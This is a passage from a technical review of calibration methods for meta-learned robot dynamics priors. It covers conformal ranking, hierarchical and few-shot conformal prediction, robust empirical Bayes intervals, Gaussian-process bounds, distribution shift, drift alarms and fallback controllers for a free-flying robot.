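At α = 0.05, the rule needs J = 19, since 19/20 is exactly 0.95. The earlier test without misses needs 59 systems. Both require widening the prior until it contains every held-out system, but their guarantees differ. The conformal probability averages over the draw of both the validation systems and the new system. As *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) points out, a guarantee of this kind does not hold separately for each calibration set. The 59-system test limits the miss rate with 95 percent confidence for the validation systems the tester has.

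The table shows how the true miss rate varies from one validation set to another.

| Validation systems | Temperature used | Average miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Miss rate exceeded in 1 case in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest | 5.0% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 59 | third largest (conformal rule) | 5.0% | 43% | 10.3% |
| 59 | largest | 1.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

Average coverage is enough for a single new robot. The tester can set α = 0.05 for all six dimensions together and use Λ₀/T̂ in the theorem of Lew and colleagues. The new robot's noise is independent of the validation systems, so the noise bounds fail with probability at most 0.05 whatever the value of T̂. Adding this to α gives the required 0.10. Setting α = 0.0083 for each dimension separately would take 119 systems.

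A company that uses the same temperature on a hundred robots should want the stronger statement, because if its 19 validation payloads happened to be easy, every robot would have the same narrow prior.

### Coverage of predictions is not coverage of weights

The temperatures above depend on the true weights, so the tester can compute them only in simulation. Temperatures for predictions can be computed from a recording. If the temperature T multiplies the predictive variance, a system's first outcome falls inside the 95 percent interval when T is at least z²/1.96², where z is the standardised error. Applying the same ranking to these minimum temperatures guarantees coverage of the next system's first outcome, even if the features are poor and the capacity assumption fails.

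Ranking can also give intervals that cover many steps at once. The tester takes the largest value of z²/1.96² in each recording as that system's temperature. With probability 1 − α, the widened intervals then contain every outcome of a new recording of the same length. The guarantee does not cover steps beyond that length, and it holds only if the new robot's inputs arise in the same way as those in the recordings.

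Setting the prior's temperature from observed outcomes is as risky with ranking as with likelihood. In the earlier example with noise variance 100, the rule chooses a prior temperature of zero about 34 percent of the time with 19 systems. The nominal 95 percent predictive interval then still covers 94.5 percent of outcomes, but the prior's interval for the weight has zero width. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this collapse without weakening the guarantee, but leaves the prior as narrow as it was.

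### Using more than one outcome per system

A system's recording usually contains many outcomes, and several methods try to use more than one of them. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied data grouped by subject, such as repeated measurements of patients. Their simplest method draws one observation at random from each subject. This gives an exact guarantee but discards most of the data, and the interval depends on the draw. Averaging over many draws is more stable but lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, although coverage in practice stays close to 1 − α. Another method, which builds intervals within each subject and then across subjects, needs at least 79 subjects with 79 observations each at the 95 percent level, and its intervals are too wide.

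Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use all the observations at once. They give each calibration system a total weight of 1/(J + 1), divided equally among its prediction errors, and assign the remaining 1/(J + 1) to an infinite error that stands for the new system. The interval's half-width is the 1 − α quantile of these weighted errors. A system with 10,000 observations therefore counts no more than one with ten, and at the 95 percent level the method again needs 19 systems.

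The guarantee is still an average over systems, so misses can be concentrated on a few unusual payloads. Markov's inequality limits this concentration. For example, if the average miss rate is 5 percent, at most one system in ten can have a miss rate of 50 percent or more. For data with independent repeated measurements, Lee and colleagues also offer sets that control the average squared conditional miss rate, which penalises concentrated misses more heavily. These sets were much wider when the model was poorly calibrated but only slightly wider when it was accurate.

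Neither method can use observations from the new system, but a robot usually needs a prediction partway through its mission. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. If the new group has o observations so far, the method keeps only the reference groups with more than o observations and picks one at random as a "donor". It assigns the donor's size to the new group and removes the donor from the calibration set. It uses half of the new group's observations to adapt the prediction and adds the errors on the other half to the calibration errors. Outcomes that have not happened yet count as infinite errors. The next outcome then falls inside the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α, again averaged over groups.

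The guarantee assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its behaviour and that observations within a group are independent draws from one distribution. The states in a robot's trajectory are not independent, since each depends on the last. If operators aborted missions because of an awkward payload, a group's size would also depend on its behaviour. When recordings have equal length, a robotics tester can avoid both assumptions by updating the model with the first o transitions of every system and ranking only the errors at step o + 1.

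### Few-shot prediction sets

Conformal prediction can also work within a new system, but it then needs plenty of data from that system. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, reduce this need with meta-learning. They train one model to score how poorly a candidate answer fits the new task's few examples. Another model predicts the cutoff below which most correct answers' scores should fall. Separate calibration tasks then show how far the predicted cutoffs are off, and a single correction λ makes up for this. It is the smallest λ for which

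(1/(J + 1)) Σⱼ Fⱼ(Q̂ⱼ + λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where Q̂ⱼ is the predicted cutoff on calibration task j and Fⱼ is the true distribution of its scores. The table gives the average sizes of sets with a target coverage of 95 percent. For chemical activity, which is a regression problem, size means the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale.

| Problem | Conformal prediction within the task | Meta-learned cutoff | Meta-learned cutoff, 90% confidence over calibration samples |
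|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 10 classes | 10.00 | 3.80 | 3.98 |
| Relations in text, 10 classes | 10.00 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| Chemical activity | infinite | 3.44 | 5.25 |

At the 95 percent level, ordinary conformal prediction returned every possible answer because it needs at least 19 examples and had only 16 per class or chemical task. At 90 percent, its prediction sets contained 4.22 image classes on average, compared with 2.85 for the meta-learned version.

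Fisch and colleagues guarantee coverage on average over tasks. The version in the last column adds confidence over the examples sampled from the calibration tasks, but it still doesn't guarantee good coverage on most individual tasks. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) provide that guarantee in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their guarantee uses three separate probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration tasks and their data, the chosen cutoff gives a miss rate of at most ε on future data from a new task, for at least a fraction 1 − α of draws of that task and its adaptation examples.

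The algorithm applies the same Clopper–Pearson test twice. Within each calibration task, it finds a cutoff whose miss rate is below ε with confidence 1 − α/2. It then applies the test to these cutoffs to find one that is conservative enough for a fraction 1 − α/2 of tasks, with confidence 1 − δ. The two allowances of α/2 add up to α. For ε = α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the smallest possible calibration set has 59 systems, as in the earlier test, with 29 independent outcomes each.

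Park and colleagues used far more data and a much stricter δ of 0.00001. On the miniImageNet photographs, they calibrated on 500 tasks with 2,500 examples each and adapted to each new task with 25 examples. Their prediction sets kept the miss rate below 10 percent on at least 90 percent of test draws. The method of Fisch and colleagues did not achieve this, nor did pooling all the calibration examples as if they came from one task. Calibrating directly on 20 extra examples per class from the new task did, but gave larger sets.

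These 500 tasks are not fully independent, because each combines five classes from the same 16. The test tasks use 20 other classes. The proof assumes that calibration and test tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, so the method tolerated some violation of its assumption in this experiment. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold exactly and leave relaxing it to later work.

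More recent methods differ mainly in where they get the calibration data. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a transformer that learns each new task from examples in its input. The guarantee holds for any model and any number of examples, but only if the examples within the task are exchangeable with the test point, and successive robot states are not exchangeable. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) reuses calibration data from other network conditions. It meta-learns how strongly to weight those data based on context variables that describe the new condition, so it needs no data from that condition. For a robot, the context might be the payload's measured mass. Errors in the learned weights can reduce coverage. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) also weights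 historical tasks by relevance, and its coverage guarantee includes explicit penalties for departures from exchangeability.

All these few-shot guarantees concern one prediction at a time, so none of them bounds the robot's weights or covers a whole mission.

### Intervals for weights when the prior isn't normal

A method from economics does cover parameters, and it works with noisy real data. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2021), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, consider many units, such as teachers or neighbourhoods, each with an unknown effect θᵢ. A researcher has a noisy estimate Yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σ²) of each effect and learns a normal prior N(0, μ₂) from all of them. With w = μ₂/(μ₂ + σ²), the usual 95 percent interval is

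wYᵢ ± 1.96√w σ.

This is also ALPaCA's posterior interval for a single weight with prior mean zero, after one observation with a feature of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues show that the interval can cover as few as 74 percent of the effects, even if the prior's mean and variance are exactly right. The worst case occurs when w is close to zero, so that the data add almost nothing to the prior. For example, if 74 percent of units sit exactly at the prior mean and 13 percent lie just beyond 1.96 standard deviations on each side, the variance is correct but the interval misses 26 percent of the units. This is the most that Chebyshev's inequality allows, since 1/1.96² ≈ 0.26. Worst-case coverage rises as the data get more weight, to about 85 percent at w = 0.1 and 93 percent at w = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the rule of thumb that coverage falls short by less than five percentage points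 when w is at least 0.3.

The same reasoning gives a much weaker bound for an ellipsoid in 32 dimensions. If the prior's mean and covariance are right, the squared distance of the true weights averages 32, and the free-flyer's threshold is 54.3. By Markov's inequality, as many as 32/54.3 = 59 percent of systems could lie outside a set with a stated coverage of 99.17 percent. A correct mean and covariance are therefore not enough for the theorem.

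The robust interval has the same centre but a larger multiplier χ, and its half-width is χwσ. Shrinking the estimate towards zero introduces a bias, which has size b = (1 − w)|θᵢ|/(wσ) in units of the estimate's standard error. For a given b, the interval misses with probability

r(b, χ) = Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The average of b² must equal σ²/μ₂. Among all distributions of b that satisfy this condition, Armstrong and colleagues find the one with the highest average miss rate, then choose χ so that even this rate is at most 5 percent. At w = 0.5, the interval comes out about 18 percent wider than the normal one.

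Using the fourth moment as well as the variance makes the interval much narrower when there are few data. Before any observation, Chebyshev's inequality requires 4.47 prior standard deviations for 95 percent coverage, compared with 1.96 for a normal prior. If the kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) is known to be 3, as for a normal distribution, 2.68 are enough. At the free-flyer's level of 99.17 percent, the figures are 10.95 for Chebyshev's inequality, 2.64 for a normal prior and 4.05 with known kurtosis.

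Armstrong and colleagues recommend the version that uses both moments. When the effects are normal, its intervals are at most 11.4 percent wider than the normal intervals if w is at least 0.1, and up to 39 percent wider otherwise. They applied the method to estimates of how growing up in different American neighbourhoods affects children's later incomes. On average, the robust intervals were 12 to 25 percent as long as intervals that ignored the other neighbourhoods.

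The simulations used 100 units, ten normally distributed measurements of each and a target of 95 percent coverage. Across 24 designs, the lowest average coverage was 91.8 percent for the recommended interval and 79.2 percent for the normal interval. With skewed noise, the robust interval's coverage fell to 87.8 percent. The guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the number of units grows, because the method has to estimate the moments. A few dozen robots would give a poor estimate of a fourth moment, since one unusual payload can dominate it.

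The coverage is also an average over systems, and it is lowest for extreme ones. Coverage is only about 60 percent for a system whose weight is three prior standard deviations from the mean, in the version that uses only the second moment with w = 0.5. A tester would still need the capacity assumption and an unbiased estimate of each weight with known noise. The interval covers one weight at one time, so to protect the robot throughout a mission, the tester could use the moments to widen the prior's ellipsoid and then apply the theorem of Lew and colleagues.

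Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, estimates the whole distribution of effects instead of only two of its moments. The interval runs between two quantiles of the resulting posterior. Its coverage converges to 95 percent, both on average and for units with a given observed estimate. The robust intervals can remain too wide even with unlimited data.

The convergence is very slow because normal noise damps a feature of the prior with frequency t by a factor exp(−σ²t²/2), and recovering that feature multiplies the sampling error by exp(σ²t²/2). Finer detail therefore takes exponentially more units to recover. Xie proves that the error in coverage for a given observed estimate shrinks only logarithmically, and that no method can achieve a better rate in general. Going from 100 to 10,000 units halves an error that shrinks as 1/log n, but reduces one that shrinks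 as 1/√n by a factor of ten. In simulations, the intervals still stayed close to the stated coverage in small samples. The normal intervals were usually shortest but could fall far below the stated coverage, and robust intervals based only on the second moment were often wider than necessary.

### Gaussian processes with unknown hyperparameters

Robots and optimisers often need a bound on a function f that holds at every input x simultaneously. For a Gaussian process with known hyperparameters, such bounds can take the form |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β σ(x), where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and β is a theoretical constant. If the lengthscale is too long, σ grows too slowly away from the data and the bound fails.

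Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, allow for an unknown lengthscale in each input dimension. They start with a hyper-prior over the lengthscales, update it with the data, and find lower limits ϑ′ᵢ and upper limits ϑ″ᵢ that contain all of them with high posterior probability. With n inputs,

γ² = (ϑ″₁/ϑ′₁) × … × (ϑ″ₙ/ϑ′ₙ),

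and the error is at most

γ(√β_max + 2‖y‖/σₙₒᵢₛₑ) σ_ϑ′(x),

where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of observations, β_max is the largest β within the limits, and σ_ϑ′ uses the shortest lengthscales. The proof rests on the fact that γσ_ϑ′ is at least as large as the standard deviation for any lengthscales in the range.

The bound can be extremely wide. The free-flyer's model has nine inputs, and if the data determine each lengthscale only to within a factor of two, γ is √512, or about 23. A hundred observations that are typically three times as large as the noise add 60 inside the bracket. Capone and colleagues note that smaller values of γ often suffice, for example with the common squared-exponential kernel. They also allow a smaller value for the term in ‖y‖, which covers differences between the means predicted with different lengthscales, if those differences are small. In their experiments,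 the bound performed significantly better than both an ordinary Gaussian process and one that averages over hyperparameters.

The result covers function values at all inputs, but only for one fixed dataset. Using it throughout a mission would require dividing the failure probability among the updates. The result also assumes that the function is a sample from a Gaussian process whose lengthscales come from the stated hyper-prior. If that hyper-prior rules out the true lengthscales, more data cannot correct the error. The theorem applies only to kernels that depend on the difference between inputs, which excludes ALPaCA's learned features.

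The main alternative treats the function as fixed and assumes a bound on its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm measures how large and rough the function is relative to the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive such a bound from what they know about a machine. Most implementations of the cautious optimiser SafeOpt instead set √β to a constant such as 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), an earlier paper by the group, tested this choice on 100 random functions. Some of the functions left the supposed confidence region, and running SafeOpt with this setting led to safety violations.

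*PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) address this by estimating the norm from data. The 2025 paper gives statistical guarantees for the estimate and tests its method on a real inverted pendulum. But measurements of one function can't rule out a narrow spike between the measured points, so any such guarantee must rest on some further assumption about the function.

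Fiedler and colleagues drop the norm altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs only a limit E on the size of the noise and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change. If a measurement at xᵢ gave yᵢ, a new setting x is safe whenever

yᵢ − E − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. If yᵢ is 2 above the threshold, E is 0.5 and L is 3, every setting within a distance of 0.5 is safe. The Gaussian process only decides which safe setting to try next, so a bad prior wastes time without causing harm. The guarantee covers function values at all inputs and all times. Physical knowledge can often supply L. For example, if the robot and its cargo weigh at least 25 kg, an extra newton of force changes the acceleration of their centre of mass by at most 0.04 m/s².

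For ALPaCA, a known norm bound and a sufficiently wide prior turn out to be the same assumption. If no combination of its features is zero everywhere, the norm of the difference between the true function and the prior mean is

√((θ⋆ − θ̄₀)ᵀΛ₀(θ⋆ − θ̄₀))/σ.

The free-flyer's credible set therefore bounds the norm by √54.3 ≈ 7.4 in each dimension. An engineer with a single unknown function can't check this bound, but a tester can compute the norms for each system in a simulated family. The ranking rule then replaces 7.4 with 7.4√T̂, which bounds the next system's norms in all six dimensions with probability at least 1 − α if that system is exchangeable with the simulated ones.

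## When the deployed system differs from the validation systems

A deployed robot may differ from the validation systems because its payload comes from outside the sampled population, because the learned features can't reproduce its dynamics, or because it changes during the mission. Testing more systems from the same population doesn't solve any of these problems. A tester can still measure how large a difference the model tolerates and plan for differences beyond that limit.

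### Payloads from outside the population

Suppose a method turns validation data into a set C of weights. Someone wants C to contain the next system's weights θ with probability at least 1 − α, whatever population that system comes from. One possible population consists entirely of copies of a single system, so the guarantee must hold for every θ separately. Integrating over all possible weights then gives

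E[volume of C] = ∫ P(θ ∈ C) dθ ≥ (1 − α) × (volume of all possible weights).

If any weights are possible, the expected volume of C is infinite. If physics confines the weights to some region, C must fill at least 95 percent of that region on average to meet a 95 percent guarantee. Testing more validation systems doesn't lower this minimum, so the validation data are almost useless.

Assuming that similar payloads lead to similar behavior helps only if we know how much the behavior can change per kilogram. Suppose a tester measures some property of the robot, without noise, at several payload masses and always gets the same value. If the property changes by at most L per kilogram, its value at a mass ρ kilograms from the nearest measurement can differ from the measured value by up to Lρ, so a guaranteed interval needs that half-width. The measurements can't supply an upper limit on L, because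 a function with a larger L can pass through the same points. If a method reports short intervals whenever the data look smooth, those intervals will therefore fail to contain the true value for some functions that fit the data but vary more between measurements.

A smaller shift raises the miss rate less. If one deployed robot in twenty is of a kind absent from validation, a joint miss rate of 5 percent can rise to 9.75 percent. If the validation masses are uniform between 25 and 60 kg but the deployed masses are all between 50 and 60 kg, the miss rate can rise 3.5-fold, to 17.5 percent, because all the misses may be in that heavier range.

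Reweighting the validation systems can correct the second of these shifts. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models as judges, gives two conditions. The same input must lead to the same distribution of outcomes in deployment as in validation, and the validation set must cover every kind of input that occurs in deployment. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. Of 59 validation robots, only about 17 would weigh over 50 kg, and even with no misses among those 17, the upper bound on the miss rate is 16 percent. Reweighting cannot help with a 70 kg robot, because the validation set contains no similar robots.

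Physics is more useful here than statistics. If we ignore the offset of the centre of mass, a force changes the free-flyer's velocity in proportion to 1/m, where m is the mass. Across the simulated payloads, 1/m has a mean of 0.0250 and a standard deviation of 0.0064. A 70 kg robot is therefore only 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, and even an infinitely heavy one would be only 3.9 below. The danger is with light robots, which can be much further from the mean. The real robot that Lew and colleagues used weighs about 16 kg, which puts it 5.9 standard deviations above the mean. Before using the model on that robot, they retrained it on the lighter population described earlier. Weighing the cargo is the easiest way to guard against this kind of shift.

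### Familiar systems in unfamiliar states

A model can also be overconfident about a familiar system when it predicts far from the data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* proves this for classifiers built from rectified linear units, which make a network's output piecewise linear. As the prediction time moves further from the patient's earlier scans, the differences between the class scores grow without limit, and the probability of one class approaches 1.

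The calibration errors reported earlier, 0.64 for the deterministic meta-learner and 0.39 for the Bayesian one, come from a simulation with synthetic brain scans and ten disease scores. Outside the training period, both models were right only about 14 percent of the time. If the Bayesian model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 53 percent, still far above its accuracy.

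The differences were smaller for real patients. On 92 observations from 2016 to 2022, the errors were 0.22 and 0.18. On a later group of only 11 people, they were 0.28 and 0.18. The Bayesian model also benefited from a prior variance that the researchers chose using a small amount of data from outside the training period. A tester who knows nothing about the coming shift could not choose the variance this way.

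ALPaCA's tanh features instead level off far from the training data, so the predicted variance approaches a nonzero constant. The model's errors may keep growing after its error bars have stopped widening.

### Temperatures fitted before the shift

A temperature changes the width of a prior but not its centre. Suppose the tester has correctly widened the prior for one weight to a variance of 4, but the weight's mean is 4 in the deployed population instead of 0, with the same variance. The nominal 95 percent interval now contains the true weight for only 48 percent of systems. To restore coverage by widening alone, the tester would need a further temperature of about 3.5, and data from the old population would give no reason to choose it.

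Experiments with classifiers show the same weakness. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration degrades under shift even where accuracy is partly preserved. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fits temperatures for models of satellite imagery on clear images and then adds clouds. For one model under moderate cloud, temperature scaling changed the calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403. Under the heaviest cloud, it still improved the log likelihood but made the calibration error worse, so a tester who looked only at likelihood would have missed the harm.

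Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), recalibration methods helped recent image classifiers on ordinary and mildly corrupted photographs. But they left some models worse calibrated than before on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs, and even on ImageNet-V2, a much smaller shift.

Fitting more temperatures on the old data doesn't help either. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) finds that a separate correction for each node of a graph fails in the same direction as a single temperature. In the same study, however, a formula that takes the characteristics of the old and new graphs as inputs predicted the best temperature with a correlation of 0.99.

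A different model can be less overconfident under shift but worse calibrated on unshifted data. *Beyond Accuracy* also replaces the classifier's last layer with a Gaussian process. This roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

These results concern predicted probabilities, whereas a temperature on ALPaCA's prior has less effect as data arrive. The closest evidence comes from Selim and colleagues, who learn a temperature for their prior during meta-training. Doing so reduced the average squared error on their truck data from 0.084 to 0.059. But the temperature multiplies matrices that meta-training also learns, so unless the software restricts those matrices, the model could represent the same prior without the temperature. The improvement may therefore come from easier optimisation, and it is in accuracy,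 not coverage.

### Features that can't represent the system

Lew and colleagues had calibrated the prior of their comparison model, which uses 128 random Fourier features (waves with randomly drawn frequencies). Each row below summarises 250 randomised free-flyer problems with δ = 0.1. A mission succeeds if the robot satisfies every constraint and reaches the goal.

| Noise | Features | Exploratory manoeuvres | Avoided obstacles | Reached goal | Succeeded |
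|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Meta-learned | 2.3 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| Low | Random Fourier | 1.0 | 84.0% | 68.8% | 59.6% |
| High | Meta-learned | 2.4 | 92.4% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| High | Random Fourier | 1.0 | 84.0% | 65.2% | 54.4% |

The gap is too large to be sampling error, which is about six percentage points for the Fourier model. The number of manoeuvres is consistent with Lew and colleagues' explanation, insufficient capacity, because after a single manoeuvre the Fourier model predicted that the trip to the goal was safe and was often wrong. But a prior that was too narrow would produce the same pattern. Recovering the weights in a simulator, as described earlier, would distinguish the two explanations.

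The high success rate of the meta-learned model doesn't show that its prior is wide enough. If only one prior miss in ten ends in a failed mission, a failure rate of 6.8 percent is compatible with a miss rate of 68 percent. At low noise, the success rate also hardly depended on the allowed failure probability δ, at 93.2, 93.6 and 93.2 percent for δ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of these failures came from the planner, which approximates the reachable states with a finite number of samples. The confidence sets also change little with δ. If the prior's eigenvalues are equal, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 shrinks the initial confidence radius only from 10.5σ to 9.4σ.

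At high noise, the success rate fell as δ increased, reaching 82.8 percent at δ = 0.5. The rate of exactly 90.0 percent at δ = 0.1 offers limited reassurance, because 25 failures in 250 missions are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13.7 percent.

### Allowing for a bounded model error

In the extension of Lew and colleagues to slightly wrong models, each observation contains an extra error γₜ, which may depend on the state but never exceeds Δ in size. The main step of their proof also works for ALPaCA. The errors shift the estimated weights by Λₜ⁻¹Φᵀγ, and the length of this shift satisfies

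γᵀΦΛₜ⁻¹Φᵀγ ≤ γᵀγ ≤ tΔ²,

because no eigenvalue of ΦΛₜ⁻¹Φᵀ exceeds 1. Adding Δ√t to the radius βₜ therefore restores the guarantee for the weights θ⋆ that fit to within Δ.

Without this term, the set eventually excludes those weights. Suppose the model has one weight with a feature of 1, the prior variance equals the noise variance, the prior mean is correct, and the robot stays where the model error is always +Δ. If the noise averages out, θ⋆ leaves the set after about 19 observations when Δ equals the noise standard deviation, and after about 1,750 when Δ is a tenth of that. Small errors therefore matter little on a short mission.

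The correction is large when there are many weights. At a typical visited state, φᵀΛₜ⁻¹φ is about 32/t once the data outweigh the prior, so the extra term widens the prediction by √32 × Δ, or 5.7Δ, on each side, and more data do not reduce this. The planner must also add another Δ at every step, because even the best weights leave that much error. The correction also requires knowing Δ, and a value measured on simulated payloads is not guaranteed to hold for a payload outside their range.

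### Changes during the mission

The real free-flyer steers with eight gas thrusters, each producing at most 0.4 N. As its tanks empty during flight, the robot gets lighter and the thrusters may no longer deliver the force that the controller commands. The theorem assumes that the model's weights stay fixed, and Lew and colleagues note that changing dynamics would need a new analysis.

In the hardware experiment described in detail, the robot used almost no thrust in its first manoeuvre, then made two stronger ones to learn its inertia. It then reached the goal without violating a constraint. A controller that planned with only the mean weights collided with obstacles.

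Other runs failed to reach the goal, though Lew and colleagues don't report how many. In some, the noise and simulator mismatch mentioned earlier made the model adapt wrongly, and its estimated weights swung widely. In others, the optimiser found no acceptable trajectory or the gas tanks were too depleted. The algorithm then found no feasible route and kept exploring safely near the start. Lew and colleagues suggest resetting the weights, updating them only when an event triggers it, or assuming more noise so the model learns more slowly.

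ALPaCA adapts slowly to a change because its precision only increases. In the one-weight example with prior and noise variances of 1, suppose the weight jumps after 100 observations. The model needs another 101 observations to move its estimate halfway to the new value. If the robot resets the model to its prior at the jump, nine observations move the estimate 90 percent of the way from the prior mean to the new value.

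### Stress tests before deployment

A tester can look for a prior's limits by going beyond the training range. Selim and colleagues trained a simulated running robot on slopes between −10 and 10 degrees and tested it on slopes between −15 and 15. They also trained a hopping robot with gravity scaled by 0.9 to 1.1 and tested it with gravity scaled by 0.85 to 1.15. Their model had the lowest prediction error of the methods they compared in these and the other environments.

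If the test conditions are uniform over those ranges, two thirds of the tests lie inside the training range, so an average can hide poor results outside it. It is better to report results for the systems outside the training range separately. Selim and colleagues also evaluate their uncertainty estimates by their correlation with squared error, which was 0.68 on the truck. Dividing every predicted uncertainty by ten would leave that correlation unchanged, so it can't show whether a prior is too narrow.

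For the free-flyer, the tester could simulate lighter robots, larger offsets and weaker thrusters until the weights leave the prior's ellipsoid. These simulations would show which conditions the prior tolerates, but they wouldn't guarantee coverage. The operator can compare a new payload with those conditions before launch, but only for the properties that the tester varied.

### Testing one robot's data against the prior

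Once a robot has made some varied manoeuvres, its operator can check whether its weights are plausible under the prior. With θ̂ as the least-squares estimate from the robot's own data, the statistic for one state dimension is

(θ̂ − θ̄₀)ᵀ [σ²Λ₀⁻¹ + σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹]⁻¹ (θ̂ − θ̄₀).

The statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 32 degrees of freedom if the model is right, so a value above 53.5 is evidence of conflict at the 1 percent level. The formula requires data that excite every direction. If the data don't, the operator has to restrict the formula to the directions they do excite.

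Restricting the test can also make it more sensitive. Suppose a robot is four standard deviations from the prior mean in one of the four directions that matter physically, and typical in the other 31 directions. The expected value of the statistic over all 32 directions is 16 + 31 = 47, which is below the threshold. Over only the four that matter physically, it is 16 + 3 = 19, well above the corresponding threshold of 13.3.

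A single robot provides little information about the prior's width. If the true standard deviation of one weight is twice what the prior states, a test at the 5 percent level flags only 33 percent of systems, even when the weight is known exactly. The robot must also fly the informative manoeuvres before the test can be run.

### How late a running alarm can be

The operator can monitor every prediction through its standardised error z. To detect errors whose variance is c times what the model predicts, the monitor adds

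½[z²(1 − 1/c) − log c]

for each outcome and raises an alarm when the total exceeds log(1/α). If the model is right, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, by the same kind of argument that bounds the noise in the safety theorem.

When the variance of the errors is c times the predicted variance, each outcome contributes ½(c − 1 − log c) on average. This limits every possible test. The table assumes that the fault is present from the start and that the false-alarm probability is 1 percent. That probability applies only to the first step in the second column and to the whole mission in the other columns.

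| Actual variance relative to predicted | Best chance of an alarm at the first step, six outputs | Least average delay, six outputs | Least average delay, one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3% | 87 steps | 521 steps |
| 1.5 | 8% | 16 steps | 97 steps |
| 2 | 21% | 5 steps | 30 steps |
| 4 | 65% | 1 step | 6 steps |

In the simulation, each step lasts three seconds and the robot may travel at up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. If the errors have twice the predicted variance in all six outputs, the robot can move three metres in the average time before an alarm. A test based on outcomes can't prevent the first bad outcome, because it can only respond after that outcome has occurred.

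To detect faults that begin later, the monitor should reset its total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Otherwise a long quiet period builds up a deficit that delays the alarm. This is the cumulative-sum test that Page published in 1954. A threshold of log 10,000 keeps false alarms at least 10,000 steps (about eight hours) apart on average, but roughly doubles the delays in the table.

A fault can go undetected for longer when the robot uses little thrust. Suppose a 40 kg simulated robot loses 10 percent of its thrust after the model has learned the robot's dynamics precisely. At full thrust, the velocity error is 3.6 noise standard deviations, so an alarm is likely within a step or two. At a tenth of full thrust, an alarm takes at least 73 steps on average, nearly four minutes, and the robot may need full thrust to avoid an obstacle before then.

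A narrow prior may never trigger an alarm, because it mostly affects the first few prediction errors. Later errors look normal until the robot tries a manoeuvre that excites a new direction.

### Widening or resetting the prior after an alarm

If the robot has dropped its cargo or picked up more, returning to the original prior makes sense as long as the new configuration belongs to the population. If the robot never belonged to that population, the same prior will fail again. Suppose the prior misses 5 percent of systems, and a monitor detects 80 percent of those misses and raises false alarms for 1 percent of the other systems. About 81 percent of alarms then come from systems that the prior misses, if nothing else changes. After an unexplained alarm, it is therefore safer to widen the prior, using physical limits on the payload, than to return to the original.

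The theorem can apply again after a reset only if the new prior covers the systems that trigger alarms. The operator should choose that prior in advance and discard the earlier data, since using the same data to choose the prior and update it would count the data twice. Each restart also needs its own share of the failure probability. For example, if the operator allows one restart and sets δ = 0.1 overall, they can use 0.05 before the restart and 0.05 after it.

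### Falling back safely

An alarm helps only if it leads to action. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller for this on three streams of images whose characteristics change over time. The controller checks a random sample of recent labels and computes an upper limit on the average error. If the limit exceeds 20 percent, the system hands cases to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, instead of making its own predictions, and schedules either retraining or a return to an older model.

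| Stream | Violations, alarm only | Violations, full controller | Detection, alarm only | Detection, full controller | Recovery, full controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tissue images from different hospitals | 46 | 0 | 22 steps | 20 steps | 62 steps |
| DomainNet, photographs and drawings | 63 | 1 | 28 steps | 24 steps | 88 steps |
| Synthetic changes to small photographs | 52 | 0 | 16 steps | 15 steps | 58 steps |

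The controller detected changes only slightly sooner than the alarm alone, so nearly all the benefit came from acting on them. But the controller's guarantee covers the average error over a recent window, which can stay below 20 percent even if one prediction causes a collision. A robot needs a fallback that works even when the alarm is late.

Lew and colleagues assume that their backup controller, which holds the robot near the start, works for every payload in the population and for all permitted noise. A payload outside the population or an empty gas tank can therefore invalidate both the prior and the backup controller. The tester should also stress-test the backup controller with lighter and heavier robots and with reduced thrust.

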